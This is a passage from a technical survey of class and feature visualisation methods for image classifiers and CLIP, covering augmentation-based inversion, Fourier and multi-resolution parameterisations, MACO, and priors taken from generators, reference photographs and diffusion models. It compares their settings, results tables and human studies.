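For ViT B-32, the Plug-In images have a large advantage. Every network classified them better than the DeepDream images, except ViT B-32 itself, which classified both sets perfectly. For ResMLP-36, the two methods have nearly equal average accuracy, because most networks classified the Plug-In images better but a few did much better on the DeepDream images.

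The comparison supports Ghiasi and colleagues' practical point that augmentations work reasonably well without adjustment, while penalties may need tuning. It does not show that augmentations beat well-tuned penalties. Ghiasi and colleagues report no search for the best DeepDream weights on either network, so part of the gap on ViT B-32 may come from unsuitable weights. A person who inverts only a ResMLP has little reason, on accuracy alone, to prefer the augmentations.

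### Settings that remain

Plug-In Inversion still has settings: the ranges α and β, the amount of jitter, the size of the ensemble, the number and length of the stages, and the learning rate. Ghiasi and colleagues tuned them by eye once, on an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50, so that users don't have to repeat the tuning for each network. For example, they varied α and β for the class "tench", looked at the pictures and settled on 1.0 for both.

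Fixed settings make networks easier to compare, because nobody can tune the settings for one network until it produces the expected image. Ghiasi and colleagues saw a distinct visual style for each type of architecture, and separate tuning cannot have caused it. The shared settings still could have, because settings that suit a ResNet-50 may suit a ResMLP less well. The low Inception score for ResMLP-36 might reflect what that network has learned or a poor choice of α and β for it. Varying α and β on ResMLP-36 would help to tell which.

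The augmentations also affect what the pictures can show. ColorShift favours images that keep their class in almost any colours, so the results have strange colours. If a classifier separates lemons from oranges mainly by colour, the optimiser has to rely on other differences, such as the lemon's pointed ends, and may exaggerate them. A viewer could wrongly conclude that the network ignores colour. Running the inversion again without ColorShift, or with a small α and β, gives some idea of how much colour matters, although the noise may return.

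Centering similarly affects position by concentrating the object in the middle of the image, whether or not the classifier responds more strongly to it there. The bell-shaped target of He and colleagues does much the same. A centred volcano is therefore no evidence that the classifier has learned where volcanoes usually appear in photographs. The volcano's shape is better evidence of what the classifier has learned, because none of the augmentations contains information about mountains.

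### Restoring natural colours

Ghiasi and colleagues also started DeepInversion from Plug-In images instead of noise. Using an ordinary ResNet-50, they compared images of the same classes from each method alone and from the two combined. DeepInversion alone gave natural colours and textures, but some images were confusing or did not clearly show the target class. Plug-In Inversion alone gave clear objects in unnatural colours. The combination largely kept these objects and their arrangement, with more natural colours.

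Combining the two methods brings back DeepInversion's penalty weights and its dependence on batch normalisation, which Plug-In Inversion was meant to avoid. However, saving the Plug-In image before the DeepInversion step shows which structure arose without pixel penalties or stored statistics. Colours that appear only afterwards may come from the classifier, the stored statistics or the pixel penalties, and the images alone are not enough to tell which.

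### Features of vision transformers

Much of the same team then visualised internal features, rather than classes, in 38 transformers (Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2022, *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*). They maximised the sum of each feature's activations over all the image patches. They kept jitter (up to 32 pixels in each direction), ColorShift and an ensemble of eight copies. They also added random noise to every pixel, reducing its standard deviation from 0.5 to zero over the run, so that early on only patterns strong enough to stand out from the noise could develop much. An image took 400 updates and at most 90 seconds on one GPU.

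The team also brought back the total variation penalty, with a weight of 0.00005, likely because they were now maximising an activation instead of minimising a class loss. The class loss approaches zero once the network is confident, so adding static gains little. An activation has no such limit, and static can keep raising it. The team used the same weight for all their experiments, so the study still supports the claim that one group of settings can serve many networks, but not the stronger claim that augmentations make penalties unnecessary.

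The method worked on the transformers' feed-forward layers, which process each patch separately, but failed on the keys, queries and values, which are the vectors that self-attention uses to mix information between patches. The images for these vectors contained mostly high-frequency patterns. In ViT-B16, the keys, queries and values have 768 entries per patch, while the middle of the feed-forward layer has 3,072. Ghiasi and colleagues suggest that each entry in the narrower layers has to represent several concepts, so no single image represents it well. If so, changing the augmentations would not help.

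Placing each synthetic image beside the photographs that most activated the same feature sometimes changed the interpretation. Two of the synthetic images were clear but gave too narrow an idea of the feature. One showed a crowd of people, but the photographs indicated that the feature responds to repeated objects of any kind. The other showed a disco ball, while the photographs included loudspeakers, a record player and a performer, which suggests a feature for music.

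Images generated from transformers had better backgrounds than those from CNNs, so the team tested, without inversion, whether transformers make more use of backgrounds. They covered the main object in ImageNet photographs and measured how often the correct class was still among the top five predictions. It was for 31.59% of the photographs with ViT-B16 and 18.69% with ResNet-50. With only the object visible, the figures were 95.64% and 89.69%. Transformers thus use backgrounds better but also depend on them less, and the synthetic images had suggested only the first of these differences.

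### Inverting CLIP with text prompts

CLIP has no fixed list of classes. It turns images and captions into vectors, and matching pairs get similar ones. Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024), in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, therefore replaced the class with a text prompt p and searched for an image that maximises

cos(V(A(x)), T(p))

where V is CLIP's image encoder, T is its text encoder and A is a random augmentation. The cosine is largest when the two vectors point in the same direction.

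Kazemi and colleagues kept the ensemble and a form of zoom. The image starts at 64 pixels, grows to 128 after 900 steps and to 224 after 1,800, and the run ends at 3,400. They replaced ColorShift and centering with random rotations of up to 30 degrees, shifts of up to a tenth of the image, changes of scale between 0.7 and 1.2, colour jitter and, half the time, noise. The colour jitter has the same strengths as the version that seemed weaker than ColorShift in the Plug-In experiments. They also brought back two penalties, one on total variation and one on the sum of the absolute pixel values. They give the penalty weights only as symbols and do not compare the results with images made without the penalties.

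The images matched complicated prompts, such as a panda as a mad scientist mixing chemicals, but the relations between objects were sometimes wrong. For example, "A big dog chasing a small kitten" produced a big kitten chasing a small dog. Kazemi and colleagues thought the images were much better than those from ImageNet classifiers and suspected CLIP's larger training set was the reason. As evidence, they inverted three CLIP models with the same ResNet-50 architecture, and the one trained on 400 million images gave better pictures than those trained on 12 and 15 million. The comparison with ImageNet classifiers is less convincing, because the inversion method had changed as well.

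Some associations in the inverted images must come from the networks, because the prior's rotations, colour changes and smoothness penalties contain nothing about sex or nudity. For "A successful student in university", a different CLIP model labelled 98 of 100 inverted images as men. When the prompt specified the student's sex, the labels matched it more than 99% of the time, so they were reliable. When the prompt was an actress's name, a safety filter flagged 94 of 100 images from OpenAI's CLIP as not safe for work, compared with 43 and 53 for models of the same architecture trained on two public datasets. Kazemi and colleagues note that these associations need not appear when CLIP is used normally, to compare images and captions.

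### Later tests of augmentations alone

Fort and Whitaker tested more directly how much augmentations can do. They also inverted CLIP, usually with three models at once, and used random shifts of up to 56 pixels, random noise and 32 altered copies per step. In one comparison, optimising the pixels directly gave adversarial patterns. Adding the augmentations and the extra models gave the image some structure, but it was still incoherent. It looked natural only when they also built it from components at many resolutions, which restricts the images the optimiser can reach.

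The comparison suggests that jitter and noise are too weak on their own, and that much of Plug-In Inversion's success may come from growing the image from a small patch. It does not contradict the Plug-In results, because it is limited to example pictures and its augmentations did not include ColorShift, zoom or centering. Fort and Whitaker also found that some CLIP models gave particularly poor images for no obvious reason, so removing the penalty weight evidently does not remove all the differences between networks.

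Fort and Whitaker still set weights by hand, now on target phrases. Images made by inverting CLIP tend to contain the prompt as written text, so they added the phrase "Optical Character Recognition" as a second target with a negative weight, −0.3 for some images and −0.6 for others. They also weighted other phrases to discourage overlapping exposures and encourage a polished rendering. These weights do not depend on the scale of a network's loss, because every target is scored as a cosine between −1 and 1, but choosing them is still a matter of taste.

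A single recipe can also work for many networks without augmentations if real images are available. Shu used one procedure to reconstruct photographs from the features of nine ImageNet networks, after calibrating it on 4,096 images for each network. The quality again varied widely under the same settings. The average cosine similarity between reconstructed and original pixels was 0.938 for ResNet18, 0.702 for ViT-B/32 and 0.504 for Swin-T, another transformer.

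Augmentations have not replaced penalties in everyday use. Flovik combines padding, jitter, scaling and rotation with both pixel penalties. Hu and colleagues still rely on total variation to invert transformers, as do Heo and Choi. Computing time is one possible reason. Heo and Choi report that 128 images from DeiT-Base take about an hour on one GPU, or 28 seconds each for 4,000 updates. At the same speed, the 89,600 passes of Plug-In Inversion with a full ensemble would take more than ten minutes per image. That is acceptable for inspecting a few classes, and an ensemble of two would reduce it to about 40 seconds.

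## Restricting the images that can be searched

Besides adding augmentations, Fort and Whitaker changed which numbers the optimiser adjusts. Instead of adjusting the pixels, a program can adjust another list of numbers, z, and compute the image from it as x = g(z). The function g only has to be differentiable, so that backpropagation can continue through the image to z. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) calls g a parameterisation and explains why the choice of g can change the picture even though the objective stays the same.

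Some parameterisations can produce only certain images, so they act as a hard constraint. Others can produce every image but change the route the optimiser takes. Suppose a program stores two neighbouring pixels using a common value c and a difference d, with x₁ = 3c + d and x₂ = 3c − d. If the steepest direction raises x₁ by 3 and lowers x₂ by 1, a step on the pixels mostly increases their contrast. By the chain rule, a step on c and d raises c by 3 × (3 − 1) = 6 and d by 3 + 1 = 4, so x₁ rises by 22 and x₂ by 14. This step mostly brightens both pixels. In general, if x = Az for a matrix A, a gradient step on z changes the image by −ηAAᵀ∇ₓL instead of −η∇ₓL.

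Every pair of pixel values is still possible, so the best image is the same as before. But the objective has many local optima, each with a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which the optimiser reaches that optimum. A new parameterisation changes the sizes of these basins, and so changes which optimum the optimiser is likely to reach.

### An image as a sum of waves

The most common alternative to pixels is the Fourier transform, which describes each colour channel as a sum of striped waves. A wave's frequency k is the number of times its stripes repeat across the picture. Its magnitude r is the strength of the stripes, and its phase φ is their position. Along a row of 224 pixels, the wave adds r cos(2πkj/224 + φ) to pixel j. Changing φ by half a turn swaps the light and dark stripes. Programs store r and φ as one complex number, re^{iφ}.

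In natural photographs, magnitude falls roughly in proportion to 1/frequency, so a wave that repeats 100 times has about a hundredth the magnitude of one that repeats once. Static has about the same magnitude at every frequency. Phase determines where the waves reinforce one another, and a sharp edge appears where many line up. *Language as a Wave Phenomenon* (2025) recounts Oppenheim and Lim's 1981 finding that if two images swap phases, each result looks like the image that supplied the phase.

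### Faster progress on large structures

*Feature Visualization* recommends optimising Fourier coefficients z, each multiplied by a weight w that is larger for low frequencies:

x = F⁻¹(w · z)

F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, which adds up the waves to give an image. The weights compensate for the unequal magnitudes in photographs, so a typical photograph has coefficients of similar size at all frequencies. If w = 1/frequency and the gradient is equally strong at every frequency, plain gradient descent changes a wave of frequency 100 by 1/10,000 as much as a wave of frequency 1, because the change is multiplied by w twice, as it is by A in AAᵀ. Adam moves every coefficient by a similar amount, so the change is multiplied by w only once and the ratio is 1/100. With either method, broad shapes form long before the checkerboard patterns that subsampling layers produce.

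Colours need a similar correction, because the red, green and blue values in photographs tend to rise and fall together. The method measures their covariance matrix C on the training set, factors it as C = LLᵀ (a Cholesky decomposition), then optimises new variables u and computes the colour as Lu. A gradient step on u changes the colour by C times the usual step. If two channels have variance 1 and correlation 0.9, a step that would have raised both by 1 now raises both by 1.9, while a step that would have raised one by 1 and lowered the other by 1 changes each by only 0.1. Light and dark shapes therefore develop much faster than strong colour contrasts.

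With these variables, the pictures seemed much better and developed faster, although *Feature Visualization* notes that a fair comparison is difficult because the other settings matter too. It also leaves open whether the variables act as a regulariser. The optimisation keeps improving slowly as the number of steps grows exponentially, so ordinary pixel steps might eventually give the same result, but the variables seemed to reduce high frequencies even without any other regulariser. The number of steps is therefore part of the prior in practice, since a longer run gives fine patterns more time to grow. Zhu and Cangelosi, who also optimise Fourier coefficients, write that this may alter the basins of attraction.

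The change of variables can make a method less dependent on which network it uses. Style transfer, which repaints one picture in the style of another, had rarely worked well except with VGG networks. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* reports that scaled Fourier variables made style transfer work with a network that had previously given unattractive results.

### Fixing the magnitudes

Deeper networks were harder to invert into class images. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) used scaled Fourier variables to make ten images for each ImageNet class from a ViT. On average, the images had far more energy at high frequencies than real photographs. The researchers did not see this excess with VGG or LeNet, and suggest that boosting low frequencies no longer works in very deep networks.

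Their remedy, MACO (magnitude-constrained optimisation), works as follows:

1. Compute the Fourier transforms of many natural images, such as ImageNet's, and average the magnitudes at each frequency. This average r is computed once and never changes.
2. Choose a phase φ for each wave and build the image x = F⁻¹(re^{iφ}).
3. Add random noise between −0.1 and 0.1 to each pixel. Then cut out a random part of the image, on average 25% of it, and enlarge it.
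4. Pass the result through the network and backpropagate from the class logit to the phases.
5. Update only the phases, and repeat from step 2 for 256 steps in all.

MACO has no penalty weight, and its constraint makes two of the earlier penalties redundant. The sum of the squared pixel values depends only on the fixed Fourier magnitudes, and so does the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels, if opposite edges of the image count as neighbours. Before any clipping of the pixel values, every MACO image therefore has the same squared norm and the same total variation with β = 2.

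A 224-by-224-pixel image still has about 75,000 free phases. The constraint limits the strength of fine detail but not its arrangement, so patterns that mislead the network can still form at the normal contrast of photographs.

MACO can also produce a transparency mask from the pixel gradients it already computes. It averages these gradients over the whole run and makes areas where the average is small transparent, so a viewer can see which parts of the picture mattered most to the optimisation.

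### Automated scores

Fel and colleagues made 500 images from each of three networks: FlexiViT (a transformer that accepts patches of different sizes), a ViT and a ResNetV2. They compared MACO with scaled Fourier variables and with direct optimisation of pixels. The first score in the table is the synthetic images' distance from real photographs of the class, measured in the network's intermediate layers. FID compares the feature statistics of the synthetic and real images in a separate network. Lower is better for both scores. The last column is the average accuracy of six other classifiers on the synthetic images.

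| Network | Method | Distance to photographs | FID | Accuracy of other classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT | MACO | 1,473 | 230.7 | 80.8% |
| FlexiViT | Fourier | 1,815 | 250.3 | 39.7% |
| FlexiViT | Pixels | 1,866 | 247.1 | not reported |
| ViT | MACO | 1,097 | 241.7 | 64.0% |
| ViT | Fourier | 1,817 | 257.8 | 40.0% |
| ViT | Pixels | 1,920 | 268.6 | not reported |
| ResNetV2 | MACO | 1,248 | 312.7 | 91.3% |
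| ResNetV2 | Fourier | 1,837 | 318.2 | 37.7% |
| ResNetV2 | Pixels | 1,933 | 346.4 | not reported |

The gain in accuracy is large, but FID improves only modestly, particularly for ResNetV2. The first two scores improve when images resemble photographs, and MACO directly copies one property of photographs, so these scores partly measure the constraint. The methods also used different augmentations, two for MACO and ten for each of the others.

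A further test on FlexiViT suggests that MACO depends heavily on its augmentations. Without crops, noise or the transparency mask, its FID rose from 211.0 to 324.5, slightly worse than the 312.5 of the Fourier method without augmentations. The fixed spectrum seems to help mainly when combined with the crops and noise. Removing the augmentations also raised the class logit from about 5 to 11.7, so the network gave higher scores to images that looked less like photographs.

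### The experiment with people

Fel and colleagues also tested whether the images help people predict what a network responds to. They recruited 191 participants online and excluded 17 who performed significantly worse than chance. The remaining 174 each saw either Fourier images, MACO images with the transparency mask, MACO images without it, or no synthetic images.

In each of 57 trials, participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part. One square was where it lowered the class score most. The other covered a different object or another part of the same one. Participants had to choose the copy to which the network gave the higher class score. Some participants also saw four synthetic images beside the photographs. The trials covered 19 classes for each of three networks, VGG16, ResNet50 and a ViT. The researchers had made the task harder after a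 pilot with an easier placement of the squares, in which people without synthetic images were right 83% of the time.

The effects are differences in log-odds, where the odds are the probability of a correct answer divided by the probability of a wrong one. The last column converts each effect into an odds ratio.

| Comparison | Difference in log-odds | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|
| MACO with mask, against no images | 0.69 | 2.0 |
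| MACO without mask, against no images | 0.92 | 2.5 |
| MACO with mask, against Fourier | 0.43 | 1.5 |
| MACO without mask, against Fourier | 0.66 | 1.9 |

All four differences are statistically significant. If people without images were right 60% of the time, for example, a ratio of 2.5 would raise this to 79%. The mask did not help measurably.

Fel and colleagues conclude that the Fourier images do not help people understand deeper models, because they found no significant difference from showing no images. The data do not support so strong a conclusion, since the estimates in the table imply that Fourier images raised the odds by about 30%. This effect may be real but too small for this experiment to confirm.

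The ViT was the hardest network to interpret, with log-odds of a correct answer 0.49 lower than for ResNet50 and 0.35 lower than for VGG16. These figures average over all four groups, including the one without synthetic images, so the ViT's responses may simply be harder to guess. Letting the effect of the images vary by network did not improve the statistical model's fit, so there is no clear sign that MACO helps less with the ViT.

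### What an average spectrum can distort

The spectra of real photographs vary around the average. A volcano under a clear sky has less fine detail than most scenes, while a honeycomb has unusually strong waves at the spacing of its cells. MACO cannot reproduce either spectrum. Its volcano picture must contain extra fine detail, so the sky may acquire texture that the classifier does not need, and its honeycomb pattern may be too faint. The wave of frequency zero represents average brightness, so a fixed spectrum also gives pictures of polar bears and black bears the same average brightness, unless a later step rescales the pixels.

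The constraint can also hide faults in the network. Suppose a classifier recognises a class by a faint, regular grid that one camera leaves on its photographs. Showing the grid clearly may take more energy at its frequency than the average spectrum contains. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative image, including one that shows a spurious feature, may have to depart from the natural spectrum, and that it would then score worse on their own metrics.

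They justify fixing the magnitude by saying that people recognise objects mainly by phase. However, one paper they cite, by Guyader and colleagues (2004), calls rapid scene categorisation "an amplitude-based process" in its title, where amplitude means magnitude. Evidence about people also does not settle what matters to a classifier. *The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations* (2026) applies the phase swap inside classifiers, but cautions that phase means something different in each type of network it tests.

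### Building the image at many resolutions

Fort and Whitaker's method, Direct Ascent Synthesis, leaves the spectrum free. It adds up components P_r of different resolutions, from a single colour for the whole picture to a full grid of 224 by 224 pixels:

x = ½ + ½ tanh(Σ_r resize(P_r))

The program enlarges every component to full size before adding them together. The tanh function keeps the sum in the valid range of pixel values. The optimiser adjusts all the components at once, whereas the zoom in Plug-In Inversion starts with a small image and adds detail later.

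Each value in the 2 × 2 component affects a quarter of the picture, or about 12,500 pixels, and its gradient is roughly the sum of those pixels' gradients. The pixel gradients add up if they have the same sign across the area and cancel if they alternate like a checkerboard, so large shapes develop quickly and static develops slowly. The finest component could produce any image by itself, so Direct Ascent Synthesis, like the scaled Fourier variables, changes the path the optimiser takes without ruling out any image.

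The power spectrum (squared magnitude) of the finished pictures falls as about 1/frequency², as in natural photographs. Fort and Whitaker take this as evidence that the method leads to natural solutions. But the parameterisation could produce much of this slope with any network. A component of resolution r can represent waves of up to about r/2 repeats, and it amplifies their gradient by about (224/r)². If every resolution from 1 to 224 is used, the total amplification of a wave is roughly proportional to 1/frequency, except for the finest waves. A gradient with equal strength at all frequencies would then produce a step with a power spectrum close to 1/frequency². Repeating the procedure with an untrained network would show how much of the slope depends on what CLIP has learned.

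The content of the pictures is better evidence about CLIP. Nothing in the parameterisation describes a volcano, yet four runs for an eruption in Iceland all produced a plume above a landscape. Images of national flags were far from perfect but recognisable, including the cross on the Swiss one. Fort and Whitaker also reconstructed photographs from their CLIP vectors, which contain 512 numbers compared with 150,528 in the image. Both reconstructions of each photograph showed its main objects, colours and layout, but the details varied. The vector probably contains those shared features, and the details may depend on the random start and the parameterisation.

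Fort and Whitaker conclude that all discriminative models, which are trained to label or describe images, contain the beginnings of an image generator. Their results support this for some CLIP models. But they judged the images from examples, without scoring them, and CLIP learned from captions that describe far more than an ImageNet label does. The parameterisation also gave more pleasing results than raw pixels in style transfer, which did not use CLIP, though they call this comparison somewhat subjective. This result suggests the parameterisation is useful with other networks, but does not show that an ordinary classifier could generate whole scenes.

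### Settings and current use

None of these methods needs a penalty weight, but all of them still have settings:

| Method | Optimiser, learning rate and steps | Random changes | Statistics from real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled Fourier variables | Adam, 0.05, 2,560 steps | Shifts of up to 16 and then 8 pixels, scaling by up to 5%, rotation by up to 5° | Colour correlations |
| MACO | NAdam, 1.0, 256 steps | Crops averaging 25%, noise of up to 0.1 | Average magnitude spectrum |
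| Direct Ascent Synthesis | Gradient descent, 0.2, 100 steps | Shifts of up to 56 pixels, noise with standard deviation 0.2 | None |

MACO's settings should transfer best. NAdam, a variant of Adam, largely cancels the scale of the gradient, so a learning rate of 1.0 turns each phase by roughly one radian per step, whatever the size of the network's logits. Fel and colleagues used the same settings for all three networks in their automated tests. The spectrum transfers between networks trained on similar photographs, but for an X-ray classifier it would make sense to compute a new one from X-rays. In Direct Ascent Synthesis, the steps grow with the gradient, so replacing CLIP's cosine score with a class logit would probably require a new learning rate.

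Recent work has mostly kept MACO's settings. In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) used MACO as a step towards explaining a classifier's decisions in words. For each photograph, they found the six neurons that contributed most to the prediction and generated an image that activated them. For five networks, they doubled the number of steps to 512 and left the other settings unchanged. They then checked whether each network predicted the same class for the synthetic image as for the photograph.

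| Network | Neurons of the network itself | Features of a sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 92% | 80% |
| ResNet-50 | 92% | 83% |
| DINO ResNet-50 | 79% | 48% |
| ViT | 11% | 99% |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | 8% | 89% |

DINO networks learn their features without labels. The settings worked for both transformers once the target was a set of autoencoder features, so MACO was probably not the main obstacle. Yamauchi and colleagues suggest that individual transformer neurons mix several features. Because each network classified its own images, a high score shows that the optimisation recovered the class, but a person might still misinterpret the picture.

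They also found that MACO tends to repeat patterns across the image. The crops are a likely cause. Each crop shows only part of the image, so repeating the feature in every region keeps the activation high wherever the crop falls. To work around the repetition, Yamauchi and colleagues cut six patches from around the centre of the finished image and average their similarity to each candidate description.

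Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, use MACO to search for an image that contains as little evidence as possible for any class. They do this by minimising the squared length of the network's last activations before the class scores. Such images can replace parts of a photograph in tests of which pixels matter to a prediction. The results differed greatly between a ResNet50V2 and a ViT, and the fixed spectrum cannot explain that if it was the same for both. But the researchers note that the optimiser may not find the best solution, so some of the difference could come from the starting phases, which could be measured with several runs per network.

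## Taking the prior from real images or a generative model

Hand-written priors leave out most of what makes a photograph plausible, such as a dog having only one head. A researcher can instead take the prior from photographs, either by training a network to produce realistic images or by comparing the synthetic image with real examples. The resulting images look much more natural, but it is harder to tell what the classifier contributed.

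### Optimising the input of an image generator

*Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) computed the image as x = G(z), where G is a trained generator. Dosovitskiy and Brox had trained G to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from 4,096 activations of CaffeNet, a minor variant of AlexNet. The reconstructions had to resemble the photographs, produce similar activations in CaffeNet, and be classified as real by a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. Generators trained against a discriminator are called generative adversarial networks (GANs).

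To visualise a neuron with activation a, the optimiser leaves both networks fixed and looks for the code z that maximises

a(G(z)) − λ‖z‖, with λ = 0.005

Using the generator still required tuning. Unusual codes gave poor images, so Nguyen and colleagues also limited each number in z to a range based on its values for real photographs. They chose λ, the learning rate and the number of steps by random search, keeping the settings that gave the best-looking images. They could not have chosen the settings by the neuron's activation, because it did not correlate with how recognisable the images were.

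Codes from convolutional layers gave repeated fragments, while codes from a fully connected layer, where every value depends on the whole image, gave coherent objects. A convolutional code describes each region separately, so the optimiser can't easily control whether the image contains one robin or four.

The same generator worked less well for GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 than for CaffeNet. A poor picture of a ResNet-50 class may therefore reflect a mismatch between the classifier and the generator. Nguyen and colleagues say that finding a prior that works equally well for all architectures is an open problem.

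Another weakness was that images of one class nearly all had the same composition, such as a close-up of a single cardoon plant against a green background. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, therefore drew varied samples instead of looking for one best image. Their basic update is

x ← x + ε₁ ∇log p(x) + ε₂ ∇log p(y|x) + noise of standard deviation ε₃

The first gradient makes the image more like a generic photograph, the second makes it more like the chosen class, and the noise keeps the search moving. They estimated ∇log p(x) with a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to remove noise from its input. Its output minus its input points roughly towards more probable images.

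This update includes several older methods as special cases. With ε₁ = ε₃ = 0, it is the unconstrained search that produced the fooling images. With a bell-shaped p(x) and no noise, it is the search with a squared-norm penalty of weight ε₁/ε₂. Under Bayes' rule, ε₁ and ε₂ should be equal, but Nguyen and colleagues got better results by setting them separately. Their best version applied the update to a generator's code, with ε₁ = 10⁻⁵, ε₂ = 1 and ε₃ = 10⁻¹⁷. A large ε₁ made the images generic, so even a learned prior needed a hand-set weight.

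The samples were more varied. For a hidden AlexNet neuron known as a face detector, they included human faces, dog faces and objects that barely resemble faces, such as the windows of a house. The generator, trained on ImageNet, could also draw alleys and hotel rooms for a classifier of places. But when Nguyen and colleagues used a captioning network instead of a classifier, the generator often failed to draw people or giraffes, which are not ImageNet categories.

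### Matching a single photograph

Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *IMAGINE*, took the prior from one reference photograph x₀. They wanted realistic variations of that photograph, not explanations of a classifier, but the method is a form of class inversion. It keeps the class loss and the two pixel penalties, and adds

Σ_l ‖μ_l(x) − μ_l(x₀)‖ + ‖σ_l(x) − σ_l(x₀)‖

where μ_l and σ_l are the mean and standard deviation of each channel at layer l. The sum runs over four layers of a ResNet-50. DeepInversion matches averages over the whole training set, but here a picture of an ostrich only has to match another picture of an ostrich. The means and standard deviations don't record positions, so the bird can move or change its pose.

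This was not enough to make fine detail look real. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a discriminator during the inversion to distinguish small patches of the synthetic image from patches of the reference. The inversion ran for 2,000 steps without the discriminator and another 2,000 with it. The feature term had a weight of 5, and the results were stable for any value above 1. The discriminator had a weight of 10, and the two pixel weights came from DeepInversion.

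The discriminator is not part of the classifier, so realistic feathers in the final image may come entirely from the reference photograph. The ostrich's general shape depends on both the classifier's features and which ostrich Wang and colleagues chose. The image is therefore weak evidence of how the classifier represents ostriches in general.

### Matching whole distributions of activations

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) use many reference images in *VITAL*. They match the complete list of activation values in each channel, not just the mean and standard deviation, because they had observed that activations do not consistently follow a bell curve.

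The program sorts a channel's activations within each reference image from lowest to highest. It then averages the lowest values across the images, then the second-lowest values, and so on. Suppose a channel has four positions and the averages are 0, 1, 2, 8. If the synthetic image has activations 3, 9, 1, 5, the program gives the highest average as a target to the position with the highest activation and continues down the ranking. The targets are then 1, 8, 0, 2, and the mean squared difference is (4 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 3.75.

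An image that repeats the feature everywhere, with activations 8, 8, 8, 8, has a mean squared difference of 37.25. The loss therefore discourages the repetition that often spoils other methods' images, unless the photographs are repetitive too. It does not determine where the feature appears, because the targets are assigned according to the ranking of activations in the synthetic image.

With A_l(x) for the activations at layer l and T_l for their targets, the full objective is

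minimise Σ_l w_l · mean[(A_l(x) − T_l)²] + α_TV R_TV(x) + α_ℓ2 R_ℓ2(x)

For a class, the references are 50 random training photographs of that class. For an internal neuron, they are the 50 image patches that activate it most, each from a different photograph. A neuron that detects animal faces may often be active in photographs with grass, so matching all activations would add grass to its picture. To prevent this, Görgün and colleagues multiply each activation by its relevance to the neuron, which they calculate with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method divides the neuron's activation, layer by layer, among the earlier activations that produced it.

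Even when the method uses real images, someone must still choose the layer weights w_l for each network. For class images, the weights are all 1 for ResNet50 and ViT-L-16. The last block has a weight of 100 for DenseNet121 and 0.1 for ViT-L-32, while the first block has a weight of 10 for ConvNeXt.

### Recognisable images and their sources

Görgün and colleagues generated three images for every ImageNet class and classified them with CLIP. The table shows how often CLIP chose the right class.

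| Inverted network | Real photographs | VITAL | DeepInversion | MACO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 69.1% | 66.6% | 29.9% | 12.9% |
| DenseNet121 | 70.6% | 58.7% | 10.0% | 9.3% |
| ConvNeXt | 65.7% | 63.5% | not applicable | 7.2% |
| ViT-L-16 | 64.8% | 68.2% | not applicable | 3.9% |
| ViT-L-32 | 65.8% | 56.0% | not applicable | 17.5% |

Networks other than the inverted one can thus also recognise VITAL's images. But the comparison may be unfair to MACO. Görgün and colleagues' ResNet50 recognised only 29.4% of the MACO images made from it, whereas Fel and colleagues reported that other classifiers recognised 64% to 91% of their MACO images. The networks were different, but Görgün and colleagues' version of MACO may also have worked less well.

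People found VITAL's images easier to understand too. In one study, 58 participants rated how well images matched a class name or a neuron's reference patches, and described other images in their own words. VITAL did best in all three tasks. A second study, with 42 participants, followed the design of Fel and colleagues' experiment. Participants answered correctly about classes 100% of the time with VITAL or DeepInversion and 92.9% with MACO. For internal neurons, they were correct 95.2% of the time with VITAL and 88.9% with MACO. This second study covered only four classes and nine neurons of one ResNet50.

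VITAL's objective for class images contains no class score. The class affects the image only through the choice of photographs, so the image can show features that the network computes but does not use to recognise the class. Görgün and colleagues leave relevance out of their standard class images, but they also tried adding it. For "agaric", a type of mushroom, the version without relevance showed the whole mushroom, while the version with it showed mainly the cap and its colour. They describe this as a trade-off between images that people understand and images that are faithful to the network's reasoning.

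The images closely follow the reference photographs. In another experiment, Görgün and colleagues added 20 photographs from other classes to the reference set, and CLIP's accuracy on the resulting images fell from 66.6% to 47.3%. The inverted ResNet50 still assigned 99.9% of them to the intended class, so the change in appearance made almost no difference to its decision. Choosing the references at random from all classes produced incoherent images.

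### Steering a diffusion model with a prompt

Diffusion models provide a more general prior. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and can turn pure noise into a realistic picture by removing a little at a time. Many also take a text prompt that determines what appears in the picture.

Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024), in *Diffexplainer*, optimise the prompt. They don't search for words, but for vectors t in the space in which the model represents words:

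minimise over t the average over z of L(f(G(z, t)), y)

Here z is the initial noise and G is the complete diffusion process. The program draws new noise at every optimisation step, because a prompt fitted to one z would not work with another. Backpropagation has to pass through every denoising step, so Pennisi and colleagues use a fast diffusion model that needs fewer than ten. They use no penalty or penalty weight, since G already tends to produce realistic images.

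Pennisi and colleagues wanted to find spurious features, which influence a classifier although they are not part of the object. For "padlock", their method produced a pattern of wood with no padlock. To detect such cases automatically, they generated ten images for each of a class's five most important features and used a segmentation model to measure how much of each image the named object covered. They called a feature spurious if the average coverage was below a threshold.

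DEXTER, a 2025 method by Carnemolla and colleagues, searches only prompts made of actual words. The results are easier to read, but many internal features have no short description. In a test on one such feature, run by the developers of a competing method, DEXTER reached an activation of only 1.4, while other methods reached about 15. A competitor's test on a single feature is weak evidence about DEXTER in general.

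### The closest distribution to natural images

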